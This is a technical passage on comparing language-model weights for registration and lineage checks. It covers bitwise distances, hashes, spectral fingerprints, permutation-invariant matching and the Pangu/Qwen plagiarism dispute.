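The threshold of 4 is near the bottom of the range that the simulation predicts for genuine relatives, so a fine-tuned model with a distance of 5 would be ordinary according to the simulation but would fail the test. The high accuracy suggests that most real fine-tuned models score below 4 and that the simulated range is too high. An appendix to the earlier version of the paper supports this reading, because Wang and colleagues give the range there as 1.5 to 6, from almost the same assumptions. Even a minimum of 1.5 is hard to reconcile with changes that start at 0.00, since an unchanged model has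 a bit distance of zero.

Misclassifying about one pair in 15 only wastes some disk space in a storage system, but it would concern a regulator more, and the regulator would want to know which kind of error was more common. The accuracy also depends on how many of the pairs were easy to classify. The test was meant only to sort models into families, so a developer could retrain a registered model heavily enough to need a new review and still keep its distance from the original well below 4.

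### Exact repeats are rarer than near repeats

The same study measured how much of a model collection consists of exact duplicates. Wang and colleagues searched a sample of 3,048 full models, 43 terabytes in all, for repeated pieces of four sizes. The smallest were chunks, which a program cuts from the byte stream at points that depend on the content, without using tensor boundaries.

| Piece compared | Average size | Unique pieces | Storage saved |
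|---|---|---|---|
| File | 3.8 GB | 12,465 | 3.2% |
| Layer | 433 MB | 96,643 | 5.4% |
| Tensor | 45 MB | 923,384 | 8.3% |
| Chunk | 87 KB | 520,551,953 | 14.8% |

Comparing smaller pieces finds more duplicates because one changed weight prevents the whole piece containing it from matching. For example, developers often add a few entries to the vocabulary when they fine-tune a model. This changes the embedding tensor, which holds a row of numbers for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The tensor as a whole no longer matches, but most rows stay the same, so many chunks still do. Smaller pieces also require a larger index. Wang and colleagues estimate that an index of chunks for all of Hugging Face would take up 12.5 terabytes, compared with 22 gigabytes for tensors.

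Near repeats were much more useful for saving space. Removing duplicate files and compressing each model by itself saved 33%. Removing duplicate tensors and then storing the bitwise differences between fine-tuned models and their bases saved 54.1%. A regulator who relies on a list of exact hashes, however fine-grained, will therefore miss much of the resemblance between a model and its anchor.

### How many weights does training change?

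How many weights change depends heavily on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it usually produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% unchanged, even though the developers had allowed every weight to change.

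One of their cases shows a problem with using the count as a test for re-registration. More than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, but left 86% of the weights unchanged. Under a rule that allowed changes to 20% of the weights, the two would have counted as the same model.

The figures also depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected that a fixed tolerance doesn't suit BF16, because the gaps between neighbouring BF16 numbers shrink as the numbers get smaller. For weights below about 0.002, the gap is less than 0.00001, so a weight can change in the file without being counted. Zhu and colleagues instead treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring BF16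 numbers are always at least 0.39% apart, so this is the same as checking that all 16 bits match.

With the stricter rule, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. The choice of rule affects these figures. Using the stricter rule, Zhu and colleagues found that the coding model DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview shared 45.5% of its weights with its base model. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) went back to the tolerance of 0.00001 and reported 70.3% for the same pair.

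Many of the changes are evidently tiny. In Eurus-7b-kto, a model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, 28% of the weights had changed by more than 0.00000001, but only 4% had changed by more than 0.00001. Typical weights in a language model are a few hundredths, which is thousands of times larger than 0.00001.

### The number format decides what shows

During training, the software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and rounds it to a shorter format to run the model. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same reinforcement-learning updates to a 30-billion-weight model in four formats. On average, an update changed 99.5% of the weights in FP32, 2.4% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16), 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in the 8-bit format FP8.

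*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) traces the effect to the rounding loss described earlier. An update to a weight w must exceed roughly |w|/256 to change its BF16 value, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a learning rate typical of reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by around 0.000003, and by at most 0.00003. The master copy still records the step, and enough small steps in the same direction will move the BF16 value to the next representable number.

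These single-step measurements can't be compared directly with totals for a whole training run, but in both cases the number of changed weights depends on the format. A developer comparing two FP32 master copies could correctly report that nearly every weight had changed, while an inspector comparing the published BF16 files might correctly find that most had not. A rule based on this count therefore has to specify the format.

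The count is also a poor guide to which training method the developer used. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left 91% of the weights unchanged when the examples were the model's own best answers. Preference training, which they class as reinforcement learning, left about 7% unchanged when the data were unfamiliar to the model. They conclude that the count depends mostly on how closely the training data resemble the model's existing output. The two methods also overlap in Wu and colleagues' sample, where 60% of the weights were unchanged in one supervised model and 47% in one reinforcement-learning model.

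### Sparse changes and low-rank changes

Reinforcement learning spreads its changes thinly across the model. Hu and colleagues found that about 94% of tensors contained at least one changed weight after every update, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that the proportion of changed weights was similar in nearly all layers. Only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signal between other layers, hardly changed.

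A low-rank adapter has almost the opposite profile. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows, and an adapter is designed to keep this number small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor, an adapter of rank 16 consists of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the tensor's 16.8 million weights. Wang and colleagues put the typical size of an adapter file at about 1% of the base model. Yet the product of the two thin matrices generally has a non-zero entry in every position, so merging the adapter can change every weight in the tensor, except where the change is too small to survive rounding.

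Mukherjee and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning changes had at least 99% of the maximum possible rank. The merged adapter would therefore look like the larger change by number of changed weights, but much the smaller by rank. Relative Euclidean distance measures how far the weights moved, which neither of those does. A cryptographic proof can also use a limit on a change's norm, its rank or the number of weights changed as the statement to prove.

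Separate training runs tend to change overlapping sets of weights, but in different directions. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs from the same base model. In the layer they examined, the Jaccard overlap between the sets of changed weights was about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance. Wu and colleagues compared the changes in two such models and found that their cosine similarity was close to zero in almost every layer.

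If two versions of a model are each 3% from the anchor and their changes are at right angles, they are about 4.2% from each other, by Pythagoras's theorem. If the anchor was hard to obtain and an inspector compared the current model with another derived version instead, they would overestimate how much the model had changed from the anchor.

### Which model came first?

All the distances so far are symmetric or nearly symmetric, so they can suggest that two models are related but not which one is the parent. *Neural Phylogeny* (Yu and Wang, 2025) proposes using the norm of the weights to identify the parent. Training tends to increase this norm, so the parent should have the smaller one. Yu and Wang prove this for a simplified model of very wide networks. The result still holds with mild weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The four-weight example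 fits this pattern, with its norm rising from 0.678 to 0.684.

Yu and Wang tested the idea on 366 versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and 95 Llama models from Hugging Face. Given a parent and its fine-tuned child, the norm correctly identified the parent 95% to 97% of the time for Stable Diffusion and 89% of the time for Llama 2, but only 58% of the time for Llama 3, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. They used a tenth of the models to help choose which subset of the weights to include in the norm, so anyone applying the method to a new model family would have to choose again.

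A neural network trained to compare two sets of weights directly worked better. It identified every related pair in the tests on Stable Diffusion and Llama, and correctly determined which model was the parent 92% of the time for Llama 2 and 80% for Llama 3. But it needs known parent-child pairs to train on, and 95 Llama models are few to split between training and testing.

Registration dates will usually show which model came first. The norm could help when an inspector finds an unregistered model that closely resembles a registered one and needs to know which was derived from the other. Even then, it would be weak evidence if the models are recent language models. Pruning would also make the norm misleading, because setting weights to zero lowers the derived model's norm.

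### What the comparison requires

Subtraction only works if every weight has a counterpart, so the two models need tensors of the same shapes. They can't be compared directly after a developer adds a layer or cuts out rows. Extending the vocabulary causes the same problem because it adds rows to the embedding tensor. An inspector could compare the old rows and report the new ones separately, but a regulation would have to specify this, or two inspectors could get different results from the same files.

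The weights also have to be in the same order. The safetensors format lets developers choose their own tensor names, and Wang and colleagues note that some files list tensors alphabetically instead of in their original order. Software can pair tensors by name if the names agree; otherwise someone has to work out which tensors match. Within a tensor, reordering the network's neurons would make a model look unrelated to its own anchor, even if the reordering didn't change the model's outputs. Architecture-aware comparison addresses this problem.

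Both models must also be in the same number format. FP32 is a sensible choice because it can represent every BF16 value exactly. For a quantised model, the software must first multiply the stored integers by their scale factors. The result will still differ from the anchor because of rounding. As a rough estimate, if the largest weight in each group is three times the standard deviation, 8-bit rounding produces a relative distance of about 0.7%, even though nearly every weight counts as changed.

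Finally, parameter-wise distances require access to both complete sets of weights, which the authority lacks under Gao and colleagues' proposal. Either the developer has to run the comparison and prove or attest to the result, or an auditor has to see both models. In both cases, someone must keep a full copy of the anchor for as long as the registration lasts. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that this copy is the registered model before measuring anything against it.

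## What do layer-wise summaries keep and lose?

A layer-wise summary replaces each layer or tensor with a hash or a few numbers. A registry could easily store this summary when a developer registers a model, so an inspector could compare another model with the anchor years later without the anchor's weights. But very different weights can share a summary. How much this matters depends on whether the summary consists of hashes, simple statistics or singular values.

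### One hash per tensor

A Llama-type model with 8 billion weights has 291 tensors, nine in each of its 32 layers and three outside them. Storing a SHA-256 hash of each tensor takes about 9 KB. If the developer merges a low-rank adapter into the query and value matrices of four layers, eight hashes change and the other 283 stay the same, so the inspector knows which matrices to examine.

Like a hash of the whole file, these hashes don't measure the size of a change. They are also less useful after ordinary retraining, which changes most of the network. If each reinforcement-learning update changes about 94% of tensors, as Hu and colleagues measured, more than 270 of the 291 hashes would differ after one update.

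Hashing smaller pieces of a network locates tampering more precisely. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (Yang and Chen, 2025) presents a hash for locating tampering in convolutional networks, which mostly process images. The method splits the weights of a larger network into 450 blocks and computes the mean of each block. It then feeds each mean into a chaotic map, a formula that magnifies tiny differences with repeated use. After 100 rounds, it keeps the sign and four digits of the result.

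Yang and Chen added random noise to between 10% and 50% of the blocks in eight networks, and the hash identified at least 99.6% of the altered blocks. Without the chaotic map, it identified between 31% and 95%. All 450 codes fit in about 1 KB, compared with 14 KB for a SHA-256 hash of each block. But each code depends only on the block's mean, so swapping two weights within a block wouldn't change it. The test also didn't count unaltered blocks that the hash wrongly flagged. Such false alarms are plausible because the program normalises the weights first. If it does this across the whole network, a change in one block would slightly shift the mean of every other block.

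### Norms and standard deviations

Unlike a hash, a statistic such as the norm changes gradually. Norms also obey a useful rule:

‖v − w‖ ≥ | ‖v‖ − ‖w‖ |

The distance between two tensors is at least as large as the difference between their norms. In the earlier example with four weights, retraining raised the norm from 0.678 to 0.684. An inspector who had stored only the first norm could conclude that the weights had moved by at least 0.9%, when they had actually moved by 2.1%. A different norm therefore proves that a tensor has changed, but a tensor can also change while its norm stays the same. The standard deviation has the same limitation, because for weights that average close to zero it is roughly the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights.

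In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) based the lineage test introduced earlier as HonestAGI on the standard deviations of each layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). This gives four sequences with one number per layer, or 128 numbers in total for a 32-layer model. They rescaled each sequence to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then correlated it with the matching sequence from another model. They stretched the shorter sequence by interpolation if the models had different numbers of layers.

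Rescaling removes the overall size of the weights and keeps only the pattern from layer to layer, so doubling every weight in a model would leave its correlation with the original at exactly 1. Ordinary fine-tuning also left the pattern largely unchanged. The curves for Llama-3.1-70B and Nvidia's instruction-tuned version of it were virtually identical. Yoon and colleagues don't guarantee the method for models with fewer than a billion weights, where the standard deviations may be noisier.

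Yang and Chen's second hash, for detecting pirated copies, uses skewness and kurtosis, which measure how lopsided and how sharply peaked a distribution is. It recognised fine-tuned and moderately pruned copies. It also matched student networks to the teacher network they had learned to imitate, which had the same architecture. The eight networks it told apart all had different architectures, so the tests don't show whether it could distinguish two separately trained networks with the same architecture.

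### The Pangu dispute

Huawei released the language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted Yoon and colleagues' paper on GitHub. The paper alleged that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, which has several alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for each word. The attention matrices can carry over largely intact, which is one reason the paper's method relies on them.

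The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. They averaged 0.927, compared with the usual 0.3 to 0.7 among the twelve models in the study. Dunya News reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* that the paper also raised possible copyright violation and false claims about Huawei's investment in training. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that the accusers had found a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

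Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. The Star's report of the same name (2025) quotes it as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also said that Pangu's design had important innovations and that it was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on open-source work, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse code without reusing weights. HonestAGI's analysis is no longer on GitHub, but an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

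A correlation of 0.927 is evidence of a common origin, but it is hard to say how strong. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family and attributed the range to natural variation among models from one developer. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to estimate how often separately trained models would reach 0.93. The paper also cites Pangu as proof that the pattern survives training on 13 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), but this assumes that Pangu was derived from another model, which is what the correlation is supposed to establish.

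Two later studies found the same resemblance using different statistics, both computed from singular values. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, scored the pair at 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but said that confirming a connection would take more evidence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, obtained 0.91 for Qwen2.5-14B and only 0.30 for the older Qwen1.5-14B. The resemblance is therefore probably not an artefact of using standard deviations. But no summary can show how the resemblance arose, and whether Huawei broke a licence also depends on the licence's terms.

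### Singular values

Multiplying by a matrix stretches some inputs more than others. In two dimensions, the inputs of length 1 form a circle, and a 2 × 2 matrix turns this circle into an ellipse. The matrix's singular values are half the ellipse's length and half its width. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values, compared with 16.8 million weights. The squares of the singular values add up to the square of the matrix's norm, so the singular values determine the norm and also show how the stretching is divided among directions.

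They don't show which directions the matrix stretches. Take two diagonal matrices:

A = diag(2, 1) and B = diag(1, 2)

The weight matrix A = diag(2, 1) doubles the first number in its input and leaves the second alone, while B = diag(1, 2) doubles the second and leaves the first alone. Both have a Frobenius norm of √5 and singular values of 2 and 1. Their difference, diag(1, −1), has a norm of √2, so the relative distance between them is √2/√5, or about 0.63. An inspector who compared only their norms, standard deviations or singular values would not detect this difference.

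In a real network, replacing A with B could be harmless if the neighbouring layers also exchanged the two numbers. Otherwise the model would behave differently. The singular values are the same in both cases.

Small changes to a matrix can't move its singular values very far. Under Weyl's inequality, which *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) cites, no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of the change. This is why singular values change little under light fine-tuning. As with norms, a large movement proves a large change, but A and B show that unchanged singular values don't prove that the change was small.

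### Matching layers in models of different depth

GhostSpec, a method by Wang, Ma and colleagues, computes the singular values of two matrix products in each layer, query times key and value times output. The products are less sensitive than the separate matrices to some rearrangements of the network that leave its outputs unchanged. GhostSpec keeps the largest singular values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and computes the mean squared difference between these values for every pair of layers, one from each model.

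GhostSpec then has to decide which layers correspond. Suppose a developer removes the third layer from a four-layer model. The remaining layers should match layers 1, 2 and 4 of the original. GhostSpec keeps the layers in order and searches for the pairing with the lowest sum of layer differences and penalties. Each layer skipped between two matches adds a fixed penalty, but layers skipped at the beginning or end add none. The final score uses only the average difference between the matched layers, not the penalties.

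A model can therefore lose layers and still score highly. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a heavily cut-down version of Llama-2-7B, scored 0.89 against the original. A regulator would probably still want to review a model that had lost most of its weights.

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs of models, using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B as the originals, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines the share of related pairs that a test finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. A simpler version, which reduces each product to a single number per layer, achieved 0.973. The researchers chose the threshold for each method that worked best on those same 55 pairs, so performance on new models may be worse. In their Pangu comparison, Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78 even though they come from different developers, which is a sign of this risk.

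Zhang, Liu and colleagues retested GhostSpec and found more overlap between the scores of related and unrelated models. It gave Llama-2-7B a score of 0.94 against Meta's earlier LLaMA-7B and 0.91 against OpenLLaMA-7B, both of which they class as unrelated. But it gave only 0.80 to a Chinese-language model fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, so no threshold could classify all three correctly.

### Summaries that ignore retraining

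Zhang, Liu and colleagues' own method summarises each weight matrix with one number, the tail index, which describes how quickly its larger singular values fall off. A 32-layer model has 224 of these numbers. The method matched 98.4% of 128 derived models to the correct one of eight base models. But its scores also overlap. LLaMA-7B scored 0.92 against Llama-2-7B, higher than the 0.80 to 0.87 that a merged model scored against its actual parents.

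The tail index changes very little once training is under way. In one tracked training run, its pattern had largely settled by step 16,000. Adding random noise as large as the weights, a relative distance of 100%, lowered cosine similarity to 0.70, while the score based on the tail index stayed at about 0.97. Noise of that size would probably ruin a language model, but a regulator relying on this score would hardly notice it.

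SELF achieves stability by using only a small part of the model. For each of the first eight layers, it multiplies the query and key matrices in two ways. It takes the 256 largest singular values from one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues, which are related but exist only for square matrices, from the other. It then rescales each list to a vector of length 1, which gives 4,096 numbers per model. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between these numbers, and SELF counts the models as related if that distance is below 24.

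In Zhang, Xu and Zheng's main test, fine-tuned, pruned and quantised relatives of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B had distances below 21, while separately trained models had distances above 34. With a distance threshold of 24, SELF was 99.6% accurate on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven base models. That accuracy is slightly inflated because they chose the threshold partly for its accuracy on LeafBench, but any threshold from 22 to 26 kept accuracy above 99%. The main failure was a model with only a small proportion of its parent's weights.

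SELF does show roughly how much further training a model has had:

| Model derived from Llama-2-7B | Further training, in tokens | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.86 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.46 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 1.21 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 12.66 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 12.71 |

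The two most heavily retrained models stand out, but the scores of the other four don't follow the amount of retraining. All six scores are far below the threshold of 24, so a model retrained on 700 billion tokens would pass without review.

The quantisation results need checking. SELF gave the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same distance, 0.0041, although 4-bit rounding is much coarser.

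The choice of layers is a bigger problem for a regulator. SELF uses only the query and key matrices of the first eight layers, which contain about 4% of Llama-2-7B's weights, so a developer could retrain the other 96% without changing the SELF distance. Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose the early layers because they best separated related from unrelated models, whereas the two groups overlapped when they used the last eight. Those later layers might be more useful for detecting changes.

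### Eight numbers for a whole model

The smallest of these summaries comes from an October 2026 paper. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, use the gate matrix, which controls how strongly each intermediate signal passes through a layer's feed-forward block. They take its 128 largest singular values and divide each by their total, so that the resulting shares pᵢ add up to 1. Then they compute

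f = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The result, f, is the effective number of directions in which the matrix stretches its input. Two equal singular values give f = 2. Singular values of 2 and 1 give about 1.89, so A and B from the earlier example are again indistinguishable. He and colleagues divide the layers into eight groups from first to last and average f within each group. They define the similarity of two models as the squared correlation between their eight averages.

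The first test covered 29 pairs of models. The nine related pairs scored at least 0.97, and six pairs involving pruning, quantisation or distillation scored at least 0.91. The 14 unrelated pairs scored no more than 0.23. An adapted version of HuRef, which also works from the weights, separated the groups perfectly too, but REEF, which compares the models' internal activity on sample inputs, did not.

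A larger test of 120 pairs gave less clear-cut results. With 64 singular values per matrix and a threshold of 0.9, the method recognised 27 of 30 related pairs but accepted 4 of 90 unrelated ones. If the eight averages were independent random numbers, only about one unrelated pair in 3,000 would pass 0.9, so separately trained models evidently tend to develop similar patterns from the first layer to the last. A false-match rate of 4.4% might be tolerable for checking one model against its own anchor, but a search for an unknown model's parent among 10,000 registered models would produce over 400 false matches. He and colleagues list such collisions in large registries as a subject for further study.

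The score is also a poor measure of how much the weights have changed. He et al. changed the gate weights of a Qwen model by 2% of their norm in two ways. Random noise left the similarity close to 1, but a change concentrated in four dominant directions lowered it to 0.65.

### Storing a summary at registration

Any of these summaries could join the hashes in Gao and colleagues' registry. The following sizes are for a 32-layer model with 8 billion weights, at four bytes per number:

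| Summary | Contents | Size | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full weights in BF16) | 8 billion numbers | 16 GB | The location and size of every change |
| SHA-256 hash per tensor | 291 hashes | 9 KB | Which tensors changed |
| Norm per tensor | 291 numbers | 1.2 KB | The least that each tensor can have changed |
| Standard deviations | 128 numbers | 0.5 KB | A different pattern across the attention layers |
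| GhostSpec | Up to 262,144 numbers | 1 MB | Different stretching in the attention layers |
| Tail index | 224 numbers | 0.9 KB | A different pattern across all layers |
| SELF | 4,096 numbers | 16 KB | Different stretching in the first eight layers |
| Gate weights | 8 numbers | 32 bytes | A different pattern across the feed-forward layers |

With about 10 KB of hashes and norms, an inspector would learn which tensors had changed and the minimum amount each could have moved. Neither gives an upper limit on the change, so a regulator couldn't use them to conclude that a modified model was still close to its anchor.

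The developer would normally compute the summary, so the authority would need evidence that it came from the registered model. The authority would also have to choose carefully what to store, since switching metrics later could require the original weights.

A summary can reveal things that a hash of the whole model doesn't. Anyone with a list of a model's tensor hashes could compare them with hashes of public models' tensors. A match would expose a company that had built on an open model without disclosing it, even if the company had retrained most of the tensors. Lineage statistics can reveal a model's origins even when no tensor matches exactly. A summary with one number per layer also reveals how many layers the model has.

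Summaries can also help predict how capable a model is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues split 499 public models at random into reference and test groups. For each test model, they used the tail indices to find the three most similar reference models, then used those models' known scores to predict its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The average error was 1.95 points. Some of this accuracy probably comes from matching close relatives, since a random split can place them in both groups. Among models derived from Llama-2-13B, the MMLU predictions did not reliably rank better models above worse ones.

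Nobody could reconstruct the weights from these statistics, because infinitely many matrices have the same singular values. But a developer might still object to publishing statistics that others can use to learn a secret model's ancestry and rough test scores. A registry could meet this objection by showing the summaries only to inspectors.

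## How can a comparison take the architecture into account?

Two networks can have very different weights and still give the same output for every input. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output weights are (2, −1), so the network computes

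f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

Swapping the two units changes the incoming weights to (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the output weights to (−1, 2). The network adds the same two terms in a different order, so its output stays the same for every input. But a parameter-wise comparison pairs (1, 0, 0, 1, 2, −1) with (0, 1, 1, 0, −1, 2). The dot product of these lists is −4 and each has a squared norm of 7, so their cosine similarity is −4/7, or about −0.57. Their relative distance is √(22/7), or about 1.77. Unrelated lists of many weights usually have a cosine similarity near 0 and, if their norms are equal, a relative distance of about 1.41. The swapped network therefore scores as less similar to the original than an unrelated one would.

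### Reordering and rescaling

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its function the same. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes two main symmetries of ReLU networks. One is permutation, the reordering in the example. A layer with 32 hidden units has 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) possible orders, and the network computes the same function with any of them.

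The other is positive rescaling. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its output weight by c doesn't change the network's output. If c is 10 for the first unit, its incoming weights become (10, 0) and its output weight becomes 0.2. The cosine similarity with the original falls to 0.46 and the relative distance rises to about 3.5, although the function is the same.

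Ordinary training doesn't reorder the units, so simple subtraction worked for the fine-tuned Llama models described earlier. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the attention layers of almost all real models, including every model in LeafBench, keep their original internal arrangement. The order can still change for innocent reasons. If a developer prunes the third unit in a layer, every later unit moves up one place. Conversion software might also sort the units to make the model run faster.

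### Quantities that reordering can't change

One remedy is to compare only quantities that the symmetries leave alone, called invariants. In the two-unit network, multiply each unit's incoming weights by its output weight and add the results:

2 × (1, 0) + (−1) × (0, 1) = (2, −1)

Swapping the units only changes the order of the sum. Rescaling cancels out, since 0.2 × 10 is still 2.

However, an invariant discards information. A network with incoming weights (1, 0) and (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) also gives (2, −1), but it computes a different function. For the input (0, 1), it outputs 0, while the original network outputs −1.

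HuRef, the lineage method mentioned earlier, applies this idea to language models. The embedding matrix E has a row for each token and several thousand columns, called channels. Every layer reads from the same channels, so anyone who reorders them has to do so throughout the model. If the matrix P does the reordering, E becomes EP, and the query and key matrices Q and K become QP and KP. The product E Qᵀ K Eᵀ then becomes

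EP (QP)ᵀ (KP) (EP)ᵀ = E Qᵀ K Eᵀ

because P and its transpose cancel. The result has one number for each pair of tokens, and HuRef bases its similarity score on invariant terms of this kind.

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested HuRef on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of language models. With a threshold that allowed 1% false matches, HuRef recognised 87% of the related pairs, but only five of the ten in which the derived model had undergone long further training. Such training changes the invariants, even though reordering does not. Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, scored about the same against its base model as an unrelated model would.

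### Matching the parts first

Instead of avoiding the reordering, a program can work out what it was and undo it. Suppose units A and B in one network could match units X and Y in another, with these similarities:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Taking the best pair first matches A with X and leaves B to match with Y, for a total of 1.0. Matching A with Y and B with X gives 1.6. Finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total is the linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. For n units, the algorithm's running time grows at most as n³, because it doesn't have to try all n! matchings.

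Zeng and colleagues' own method, AWM, uses this algorithm as follows:

1. Keep only the tokens that appear in both models' vocabularies. About 100 are enough.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every column of one embedding matrix and every column of the other.
3. Match the columns so that the total similarity is as high as possible, ignoring minus signs. Where the similarity of a matched pair is negative, record that the channel has changed sign.
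4. Apply the same reordering and sign changes to the first model's query and key matrices.
5. Compare these with the second model's matrices, layer by layer, and average the scores.

The last step can't use plain subtraction, because some rotations of the query and key matrices cancel out when the model multiplies the two together. AWM therefore uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a matrix X with m rows, K_X = XXᵀ is a table of the dot products between every pair of rows. Let H be the matrix that subtracts the average, H = I − 11ᵀ/m, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of m ones. Then

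CKA(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / √[tr(K_X H K_X H) × tr(K_Y H K_Y H)]

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables after centring, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating all the rows together leaves their dot products unchanged, and multiplying a matrix by a constant cancels out. If each matrix has only one column, CKA is simply the square of the correlation. The columns (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) have a correlation of 0.5, so their CKA is 0.25. CKA does need row 1 of one matrix to correspond to row 1 of the other. In AWM each row stands for a channel, so the program has to match the channels first.

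The related pairs in Zeng and colleagues' test covered six kinds of change, with ten pairs for each: fine-tuning, long further training, reinforcement learning, pruning, upcycling, and extension to images or sound. AWM separated all 60 from the unrelated pairs:

| Method | Basis of comparison | Related pairs found at a 1% false-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internal activity on sample inputs | 30% |
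| Plain cosine similarity | Weights in the same position | 43% |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | Standard deviations of attention matrices | 75% |
| HuRef | Invariants | 87% |
| AWM | Matched channels, then CKA | 100% |

Most unrelated pairs scored below 1%, and the highest scored 1.5%. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored at least 96%. A one-billion-weight model pruned from Llama 3 was much closer to the unrelated pairs, with a similarity of about 4% calculated from its published result. The 90 unrelated pairs also come from only 20 models. Even if the pairs were fully independent, finding no errors among 90 would be consistent with an actual false-match rate of about 3%.

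AWM's score falls after very heavy retraining. Converting the published results back to similarities gives about 71% for Llemma and 38% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Lighter changes hardly affect the score, and WizardMath still scores 99.99% against Llama 2. Like SELF, AWM leaves out the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a typical language model's weights.

A regulator could instead use the matching step to put the channels back in order, then compute the relative Euclidean distance over all the weights. For the two-unit network, matching the units would reduce the distance from 1.77 to zero. Matching also makes unrelated networks look slightly closer, because the program chooses the best of a huge number of possible orders. Any threshold would have to allow for this.

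### How likely is a match by chance?

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, gives a p-value instead of a similarity score. The p-value is the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well by chance.

MDIR starts with the embedding matrices E and E′, again using only the shared tokens. It finds the orthogonal matrix U (a combination of rotations and reflections) that brings E as close as possible to E′. U can be calculated directly by polar decomposition of the product of the two matrices. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the reordering of channels closest to U. The strength of the match, c, is the sum of the entries of U that this reordering selects. If the models have n channels and identical embeddings, c equals n.

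For unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein assume that U is equally likely to be any orthogonal matrix. The chance of reaching c for one particular reordering is then roughly exp(−c²/2). Since the program picks the best of n! reorderings, they multiply by that number:

p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2)

With 896 channels, n! is about 10²²⁵⁸, so the match starts to count as evidence only when c exceeds about 102. As c rises further, p falls extremely fast.

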